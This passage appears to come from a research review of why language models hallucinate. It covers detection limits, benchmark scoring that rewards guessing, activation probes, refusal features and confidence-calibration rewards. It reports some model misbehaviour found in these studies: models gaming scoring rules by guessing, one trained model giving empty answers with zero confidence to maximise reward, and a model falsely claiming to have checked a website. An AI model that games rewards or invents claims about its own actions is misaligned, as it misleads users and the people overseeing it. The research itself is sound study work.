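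Abstaining also avoids this, as long as "I don't know" appears in the training data, because a model that repeats it isn't making up a new fact. The second assumption also fails for systematic facts. A model that has learned to add can correctly produce a sum that isn't in its training data. The result shows that new arbitrary facts made up by a model shouldn't be expected to be true. This is hard to dispute, but it is a much weaker claim than that every model must hallucinate.

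According to the preprint *Why language models hallucinate*, related work on models meant to cover everything valid shows that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either write some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. A model that abstains leaves out some valid statements to avoid writing invalid ones.

### When a detector can work

If a model won't abstain, a separate program might detect its hallucinations. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study when this is possible in principle. Their detector receives an endless series of true statements and can check whether the model can produce a given statement. It has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of truths, and must decide whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if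 it eventually settles on the right answer and never changes it.

They prove that detection is possible exactly when the detector could identify the real world from a list of possible worlds using true statements alone. For most such lists, it could not. Suppose that in one world every whole number counts as true, and in each of the others only the numbers up to some limit do. The model can produce any whole number. After the detector has seen the numbers from 1 to 100, the number 101 might be false or might just not have come up yet. If 101 does come up, the same doubt applies to 102.

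A single number labelled false would settle the matter. The detector can assume that there is no limit until it sees such a label, a strategy that *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes in its account of classic work on language learning. (The example that Karbasi and colleagues give of an impossible case is a mistake. Their worlds are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, but a detector can identify the right one by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen.)

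Karbasi and colleagues also prove that detection is always possible when the detector is given labelled errors, and they take this as support for training on human feedback. The proof assumes that the detector is eventually given every possible statement with a label, so any falsehood the model can produce will at some point appear labelled as false. Developers have labels for only a tiny share of statements, and the theorem gives no guarantee about the others.

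The negative result also does not rule out useful signals of uncertainty. It concerns the worst case for reaching a final verdict on whether a model ever hallucinates. Semantic entropy, for example, needs no labelled errors and is informative on some question sets.

### Why tests reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but it would then score lower on the usual tests. When wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues prove that some answer always has such a chance under right-or-wrong grading, so abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes.

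They also examined ten influential benchmarks. Only WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale, gave any credit for "I don't know". Under its instructions, though, a fair answer with factual errors might still score higher than "I don't know".

Two OpenAI models show how this affects rankings. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, first without special instructions and then with an instruction to always guess.

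| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

Without instructions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it was also wrong almost four times as often. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. GPT-5-mini also chose well which questions to decline. When it guessed on nearly all of them, its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so it probably got about 9% of them right, compared with 43% of the questions it had chosen to answer. But if a wrong answer lost one point, even GPT-5-mini would have scored higher by declining every question.

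### What a penalty changes

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. To test the effect, they tried a simple way of reducing hallucination on four leading models in February 2026. The model answers each question twice and gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree. Otherwise it abstains. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores without a stated penalty and may be off by about a point because of rounding.

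| Model | Right / wrong / no answer | The same, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check removed 19 points of Gemini's wrong answers and 10 points of its right ones, so its accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. In all four models, the check lowered accuracy but raised the score with the penalty. The remaining errors were mostly ones that the model had made twice. About 13% of the answers that Gemini still gave were wrong, as were 37% of Claude's.

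Applying the penalty mattered more than telling the models about it. When Kalai and colleagues applied the same penalty without announcing it, the check still raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Announcing the penalty did make some models more careful even without the check. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

With announced rules, the check also seemed to help when there was no penalty, but the procedure was different because the model had been told never to abstain and instead picked the better of its two answers. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

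These may not have been pure language models. The researchers used the default settings of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and they don't say whether the models could search the web. The scores suggest that they mostly didn't, since some models get nearly 100% on SimpleQA, presumably with search, according to OpenAI's page.

The experiment shows which systems would rank highest under different scoring rules, but it doesn't establish the larger claim that developers would train more reliable models if the rules changed. That claim depends partly on whether models can learn to follow such rules.

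### Whether models follow the stated rule

The four leading models responded to the stated penalty. With one exception, they abstained more each time it rose, though not enough to avoid negative scores. In Moon's tests, small open models hardly responded, even when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply. When the prompt didn't offer that reply, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by 5.5 percentage points.

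Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should not answer the same question when it needs to be 90% sure. Depending on the model, 1% to 40% of questions had such a reversal.

Models' poor estimates of their own accuracy don't fully explain why they guess. In another test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right and asked only whether to give it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.04. Some models seemed to rely partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the probability in the prompt, so the test doesn't completely separate the decision to answer from the models' estimates of their accuracy.

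Training helped somewhat, but the results were fragile. Moon trained a version of OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50% threshold. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the extra sentence had the same effect.

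Applying the threshold outside the model worked better when labelled questions similar to the test questions were available. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used labelled questions to correct the probability the model gave to "yes", and kept only the answers above the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this kept answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those were right. But when the correction was based on trivia questions and tested on questions about lesser-known facts, the method scored worse at a 75% threshold than declining every question.

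Rewarding abstention seems to influence models more than punishing errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini questions about lesser-known facts and told it that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4. They then tried extreme values, changing one number at a time.

| Points for a wrong answer / for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Share of given answers that were wrong |
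|---|---|---|
| −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 42% |
| −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 43% |
| −1 / +40 | Never worth answering | 29% |

The confidence levels in the table follow from the points. Raising the penalty a hundredfold should have stopped the model from giving nearly all doubtful answers, but it had almost no effect. Raising the reward for abstaining did make the model more cautious, but it still gave 68% of the right answers it was capable of when "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer earned only 1. The model's answers changed in response to the reward, but they did not match the confidence levels that the points implied.

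This fits with Moon's results if models respond to whether abstention is rewarded but respond little to the size of the reward. Zong and colleagues got the best results by adding principles to the prompt, such as not making assumptions without evidence, and asking for a confidence score. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong, compared with 53% when it answered nearly everything. But keeping only the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence gave a lower error rate of 32%. The full prompt did better than stated confidence in Llama 3 8B, a smaller open model, where 52% of the given answers were wrong, compared with 57%.

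Some newer benchmarks report wrong answers and abstentions separately, including AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. An undated post on the blog Live in the Future gives AA-Omniscience scores for three 2026 models that their developers have since replaced. GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have about the same accuracy, with hallucination rates of 36% and 50%.

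The post divides GPT-5.5's hallucination rate (86%) by its accuracy (57%) and concludes that the model gives 1.51 confident wrong answers for each right one. That can't be correct, because the two add up to more than 100% and so can't be shares of the same questions. The hallucination rate is probably the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. In that case, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 37% of all questions and abstained on 6%, which makes 0.65 wrong answers for each right one. Claude was wrong on about 15% and abstained on 28%. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, Claude would score 42 out of 100 and GPT-5.5 only 20, although their accuracy is about the same.

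## Signals of knowledge inside the network

A model that answers when it should abstain may still compute something that tracks its chance of being right. To look for this, researchers record the model's activations and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from them whether an answer is correct. The probe doesn't change the model, and using it adds little computation.

### Training a probe

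Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a very simple design on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a trivia question and recorded the activations at the question's last token, before the model had written anything. Then they let the model answer and marked the answer right or wrong. From thousands of these records they computed the average activations for questions the model got right and for questions it got wrong. The probe is the difference between the two averages,

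w = μ(right) − μ(wrong),

which is a direction in the space of possible activations. A new question with activations h gets the score

score = (h − m) · w / |w|,

where m is the midpoint between the averages. Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0), m is (2, 1), and a new question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. The positive score puts it on the side of the right answers. Its second number makes no difference, because that number was the same on average for right and wrong answers. Real activations have thousands of numbers in each layer.

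The researchers used 10,000 questions to choose the best layer, which was usually between the middle and the end of the network. They tested the probe on questions it had not been trained on. As few as 160 labelled questions were enough to train a usable probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of about 48,500.

This score ranks questions but isn't a probability. Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which outputs a probability, though that probability may be badly calibrated on new kinds of questions.

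Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues described in 2024, estimate how widely a model's repeated answers would vary in meaning, rather than whether an answer is correct. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) point out in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* that this takes less computation than repeated sampling. Training needs no answer key, because the labels come from the model's own samples. But like semantic entropy itself, even a perfect probe of this kind can't distinguish an error the model makes consistently from a fact it knows.

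### "Will I know this?" and "Was that right?"

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) defines one measure to use after the model answers and another to use before it answers.

P(True) is measured after the model answers a question. The model is shown the question again with its own answer and a choice between "(A) True" and "(B) False", and P(True) is the probability it gives to A. This is a token probability, so measuring it requires no access to the activations. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than answers overall. For short answers, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped.

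P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of 67%. They added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict this share from the question alone. Because they also adjusted the rest of the model during this training, P(IK) is not strictly a probe. The result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that a simple classifier could have extracted this information from the model beforehand.

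A model can answer a question correctly most of the time without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model picking at random would be right about three times in four.

P(IK) responded appropriately to information in the prompt, although it was trained on questions without added information. A model with 52 billion parameters had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised P(IK) to 78%.

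A score computed before the answer lets a system decline, or search for a source, without generating anything. However, it is the same for every sampled answer to a question. If a model answers "15 June" on one attempt and the correct "2 October" on another, only a score computed after the answer can distinguish them.

### What recent probes achieve

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes only on trivia and tested them on five other kinds of question. They also trained a classifier on a numerical summary of each question's text, made by a separate OpenAI model, without using the activations of the model being tested. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

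| Test questions | Question text only | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.76–0.85 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.66–0.71 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Simple sums | 0.34–0.53 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so the question text also contained much of what the probe detected. On the next four sets, the probe did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. This suggests that the activations contain information about the model's chances of answering correctly that carries over to new subjects better than the wording of the questions does.

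Some models occasionally wrote "I don't know" although the prompt pressed them for an answer, and the probe tended to give those questions the lowest scores. Many of the wrong answers with high scores were nearly correct. Mistral 7B, for example, gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

Activations do hold information about maths, despite the failure on GSM8K. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on maths and code problems and took the probes' readings before the model began to answer. The probe for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, had a test score of 0.85 on MATH, a harder set of problems, where 1 is perfect. On GSM8K, probes for two models with 7 billion parameters scored 0.77 and 0.64. A direction learned from trivia evidently misses much of this signal.

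### How a familiar name turns off a refusal

A probe can find information that the model never uses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism behind refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They broke its activations into features (patterns that respond to recognisable concepts) and traced how the features strengthen or suppress one another.

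The model declines to answer by default. When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features become active, and features for familiar names can suppress them. The name Michael Jordan activates the familiar-name features, so the model answers that he plays basketball. The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar, so the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines. To test this, the researchers activated the features that signal a known answer during the question about Batkin, and the model replied that he plays chess.

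This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. A plausible explanation is that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall what he had written.

Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features responded to known entities and others to unknown ones, whether the entity was a player, film, song or city. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the chat model refuse questions about known entities, while strengthening the "known" features made it invent facts about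 unknown ones instead of refusing.

The unknown-entity features also weakened the attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Ferrando and colleagues found their features using autoencoders trained on the base model, but those features also controlled refusals in the chat model. Pretraining therefore seems to create a familiarity signal, which post-training then connects to refusing.

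These experiments are better evidence of a cause than a probe's score, because changing the features changed the behaviour. But they may have changed only the decision to refuse. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that pushing the activations of Qwen3 1.7B in a "refusal" direction made most of its wrong answers start like refusals. Only about a third then became actual refusals, and in the rest the model went back to answering. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, had the same success rate. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, but correct answers stayed correct.

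Something other than ignorance can also trigger a refusal. Kazei asked the same model 784 questions, and all 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. It never refused any of 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Nearly all the questions about later events mentioned a year, which may have been enough to trigger a refusal.

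### When the signal doesn't affect the answer

When asked about an unfamiliar name, a speaker can sensibly give an uninformative but true answer instead of refusing. For example, a person who has read only that Allan Peiper is a cyclist could say that he was born "in his home country". Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, call this a Gricean retreat, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a cooperative speaker should be as informative as the conversation requires but assert only what they have good reason to believe.

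They looked for this behaviour in Pythia, a family of open base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training text, The Pile, is public, so the researchers could check which names appeared in it. They took sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in" and replaced the name in each with an invented one of a similar kind to make a second version. In a sample, the typical real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in The Pile, depending on the type of fact, and the typical invented name appeared at most twice.

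A probe on the activations at the end of a name separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. Another probe, applied just before the model completed the sentence, predicted whether the completion would be specific, like "Victoria", or general, like "a region in his country". The models still gave specific completions for most sentences, whether or not the name was real, and the specific completions for invented names were usually false.

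One possible explanation is that a model's first few words constrain the rest of its answer. To check this, the researchers compared the probabilities that models assigned to prewritten completions, some specific but wrong and others general but correct. Small models gave the general completions higher probabilities, but larger models favored the specific ones, even though their activations separated known from unknown names better.

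The result is less surprising for base models than it would be for assistants. Writers nearly always follow "was born in" with the name of a place, and seldom with a vague phrase like "a region in his country". Pretraining therefore rewards a specific guess even when the model doesn't recognize the person's name. The experiment shows that pretraining can produce a usable familiarity signal without teaching the model to be less specific about unfamiliar names. It doesn't test whether post-training could teach this.

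### What a probe may be detecting

Sceptics accept that probes can predict errors but doubt that they detect whether an answer is true. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training a probe finds whatever pattern in the activations best separates right answers from wrong ones in the training questions.
2. In ordinary question sets, right answers tend to go with familiar subjects, easy questions and strong recall.
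3. Activations reflect these things whether or not the answer is true.
4. Therefore a probe can do well without detecting truth, and it should fail when a familiar subject and strong recall lead to a wrong answer.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may correctly answer that he studied there, but the same association may lead it to answer wrongly that he was born there. If so, the activations for the two answers should look alike. For an obscure person, the model may have no association to draw on, and the activations for its wrong answer should look different.

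To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. They then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the detectors' AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

| Signal | Associated errors | Other errors |
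|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row strongly supports premise 2. Page views measure a subject's popularity and contain no information about the model, yet they detected the other errors almost as well as the probes did. The best probe was far weaker on associated errors, though still better than chance.

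Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues taught Llama to refuse questions that had produced the other errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. But it refused questions that had produced associated errors about as often as questions it had previously answered correctly (28% and 29.5%), so the training did not separate the two.

Part of this overlap comes from how the researchers sorted the errors, because they selected associated errors for depending on the name as correct answers do. The test of semantic entropy on consistent errors had the same problem, since those errors also look like knowledge. But Cheang and colleagues also corrupted the activations at the name and at the last token, which the sorting had not used, and the effects were again similar for correct answers and associated errors.

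This matters more for questions about the most popular subjects, where associated errors made up about 29% of Llama's errors, compared with 16% overall. A probe that detects only familiarity would therefore catch most errors about obscure people but miss many about famous people, whom users may be more likely to ask about.

Probes for correctness may also be detecting how difficult a question is. Kazei compared them with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length, subject area and expected difficulty. For Qwen3 1.7B, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers over all the questions, and 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure ones. Both differences were within the normal variation between test splits.

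Even a real signal in the activations may add little to what is available without them. Li, Ma and Wang built a classifier from the prompt, the answer, token scores and agreement among samples, then measured how much adding activations improved it. When the task was to spot invented identifiers for cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, the AUROC rose by only 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for Llama. The identifier itself already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, so there was almost no room to improve. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama, and Llama's gain fell to 0.04 when the classifier also used the full text of the reply. The gains were small but reliably above zero. A probe might still be the better choice in practice because it doesn't need repeated samples.

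### Replies to the sceptics

In a test by Kadavath and colleagues, P(IK) reflected more than a question's general difficulty. They compared two models of 12 billion parameters that had the same design but different training text, using trivia questions that only one of the models got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions that only B got right and 41% on those that only A got right. If P(IK) measured only difficulty, both models should have had higher averages on the same set of questions. The differences were small, though, at 5 and 7 percentage points.

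Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, activations did little to improve predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included difficulty. They still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Difficulty can't explain this result, but the signal could reflect either truth or some other feature of reasoning that is going well.

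Results also differ between models. For Llama 3.2 3B, Kazei's probe beat the text classifiers by 21 to 25 percentage points on balanced samples from two trivia sets. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did about as poorly as the smaller one. Kazei notes that Llama 3's post-training included examples of refusing questions that the model had answered confidently and wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. That training could be the reason, but comparing a few models that differ in many ways can't establish it.

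These replies show that, at least in some models, probes can detect more than the difficulty of a question. None of them refutes Cheang and colleagues, whose hardest cases are confident errors about familiar subjects.

### Whether probes transfer

A probe is much more useful if it works on questions unlike those in its training data. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone and compared it with a version trained on four kinds of question. Neither training set included GSM8K. The table shows the AUROC for the 52-billion-parameter model.

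| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The ranking partly transferred, and varied training data helped even on GSM8K. Calibration transferred less well. For example, the version trained on trivia gave low scores to almost every passage-completion question, whether or not the model could answer it, so a threshold chosen on trivia would have made the model abstain far too often on those questions.

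Probes transfer more easily when the underlying task stays the same. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes to detect mistakes in bare sums, then applied them unchanged to sums inside chains of thought. They were about 85% accurate, nearly as accurate as probes trained on the chains. Kazei tested correctness probes across three sets of factual questions. Llama's probe kept 81% of its advantage over always predicting the more common outcome, but the advantage collapsed for Qwen and Gemma.

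Transfer is poor partly because the best direction changes with the task. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions learned from their smaller question sets were mostly at right angles to one another, so a question's score along one does little to predict its score along another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report similar angles between directions for science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions. When they used the science direction to choose among a model's five answers to each trivia question, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, although a perfect choice would have raised it to 46.7%.

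Some questions are ones nobody could answer from the information given, so a probe would have to detect what is missing from the question, not from the model. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) studied six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Their questions included maths problems that omit a necessary quantity, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics.

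Probes transferred well between two sets of incomplete maths problems (AUROC 0.77 to 0.97) and between two sets of passages (0.77 to 0.90). Probes trained on one set of unknowable questions were close to chance on one of the maths sets (0.46 to 0.57). Models may represent these two kinds of question differently, or the probe may have learned the style of the unknowable questions. A classifier that saw only the words could tell those questions from their answerable counterparts with an AUROC of 0.94. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that the words could predict, transfer to maths improved in several models, but they consider the matter unresolved.

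The probes did worse in conversations where the user gave the necessary information over several messages. In most of the models, probes trained on single questions scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in the layers where they had worked best. Even in the best layer, they typically indicated one or two messages too early that the model had enough information. New probes trained on conversations reached about 0.93, but much of that score reflected how far the conversation had progressed. Among messages at the same point in a conversation, they averaged about 0.80, no better than a classifier that used only the words of the user's messages.

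Kamiński and colleagues also tested whether a probe could improve a model's behaviour. They trained it on some kinds of question and used it to block answers to another kind whenever it classified the question as unanswerable. In four models, this raised the share of correct responses, counting justified refusals, by 15 to 21 percentage points. A one-line instruction to abstain when necessary raised the share by 5 to 9 points more than the probe did. The probe usually ranked questions better than chance within each set, but its threshold didn't transfer. In the two models they examined most closely, it blocked 94 to 99% of the maths problems and none of the questions from one of the passage sets.

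## Training a model to state its confidence

Most users see only a model's reply and can't read a probe. A developer may therefore want to train the model to include a trustworthy statement of confidence in its reply, either as a percentage or as a phrase such as "I think".

### What the number should match

Suppose a model gives "15 June" in nine of ten attempts at someone's birthday, and answers it repeats this often are right 70% of the time. A stated confidence of 70% would match the model's accuracy, and 90% would match the spread of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first match factual calibration and the second faithful calibration. A model that instead hedged as people do in its training text would probably not hedge at all, because people who write down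 a birthday usually know it.

Base models, which have had no post-training, seem to follow human habits of hedging. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small English, Japanese and Classical Chinese base models by counting phrases such as "not sure" and "perhaps" in their replies. None hedged significantly more on questions outside its training data, and the Japanese models, trained on Wikipedia, hardly ever hedged. The tests used few questions (30 in English and ten in Japanese), so they could have missed a modest difference. Still, one would expect this result from pretraining. A base model's uncertainty can show in how much its answers vary even if it doesn't show in their wording.

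### What prompting achieves

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, but results vary widely. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this with two models on 100 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 when they measured confidence by agreement with three further answers. However, the models made only nine and eight errors, so a few different answers could have changed these figures greatly. Rewording the request without changing its meaning shifted the confidence in the same answer by 4 to 8 percentage points on average and moved 4 to 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

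Other tests are much less encouraging. *ConfTuner* reports an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-4o's stated confidence on 1,000 questions from the same trivia collection, and averages between 0.52 and 0.62 for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters over five question sets. Meyer and colleagues had corrected mistakes in the answer key, which matters when a model makes so few errors, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

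### Why honesty earns the most

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Any confidence it states has no effect on the reward, so training gives it no reason to state an accurate one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

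reward = c − (q − c)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the true probability maximizes the average reward. When p is 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 for stating 100%, and 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27 for stating 30%.

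The formula also rewards the model for giving its best answer. An honest model earns p², which is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns nothing.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model that stated 60% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average, so it could score higher by writing something certainly wrong and stating 0%. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct.

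Some proper scoring rules, such as log loss, can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. If log loss replaces the squared penalty, an answer given with an honest 60% confidence scores 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The researchers tested this on a guessing game with five options, in which the model could also give an invalid answer. The version trained with log loss almost always gave the invalid answer, while the version trained with the squared penalty guessed right 34% of the time. On realistic questions, the log-loss version did not collapse into giving deliberately wrong answers and was only slightly less accurate than the squared-penalty version.

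The squared penalty rewards discrimination as well as calibration. The imaginary model that states 60% on every question averages 0.36 points, while the one that states 90% on half of them and 30% on the rest, with matching accuracy, averages (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. But the reward can't supply the information that the second model uses to tell its good answers from its bad ones. In the derivation, p is the chance of being right as far as the model can tell, so a model without that information does best by stating 60% on every question.

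### Testing the reward

Damani and colleagues at MIT trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Each prompt supplied eight paragraphs, but the researchers often left out one or both of the paragraphs needed, so that the model would meet questions it could not answer reliably.

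On HotpotQA, the model trained to state its confidence had a calibration error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% for a version trained only to answer correctly. The prompts contain paragraphs, so this result doesn't test a language model working from memory alone, but the researchers also used two sets of factual questions without documents.

| Training | TriviaQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | SimpleQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
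|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.8% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 13.5% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 62.2% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 12.4% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The trivia result is good for a model trained on a different kind of question. The model was still far too confident on SimpleQA, whose facts are more obscure. Its average confidence there must have been about 46%, but it answered 12% of the questions correctly.

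One SimpleQA question asks who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud, but all three versions of the model named someone else. The base model stated 95% confidence, and the version trained only to be right stated 100%. The version with the confidence penalty stated 25%, which was a useful sign that its answer might be wrong. In its analysis, it wrote that the person it had named was not well known in oceanography. It also wrote that the society's website did not provide the winner's name, but it invented this, since it could not visit websites.

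The confidences can also be inconsistent with one another. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidences in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were about 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar question sets, though the excess was smaller than in the version trained only to answer correctly.

### Other ways to train the number

Reinforcement learning needs many sampled answers. *ConfTuner* replaces it with ordinary fine-tuning on 2,000 questions with one answer each, which took four minutes on four graphics processors. After the answer, the method reads the probability w(i) that the model gives to each number from 0 to 100 as its confidence. The loss is

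Σ w(i) × (c − i/100)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss from stating the number i is (i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest when i/100 is closest to p, so the model minimizes its expected loss by putting all its probability on that number.

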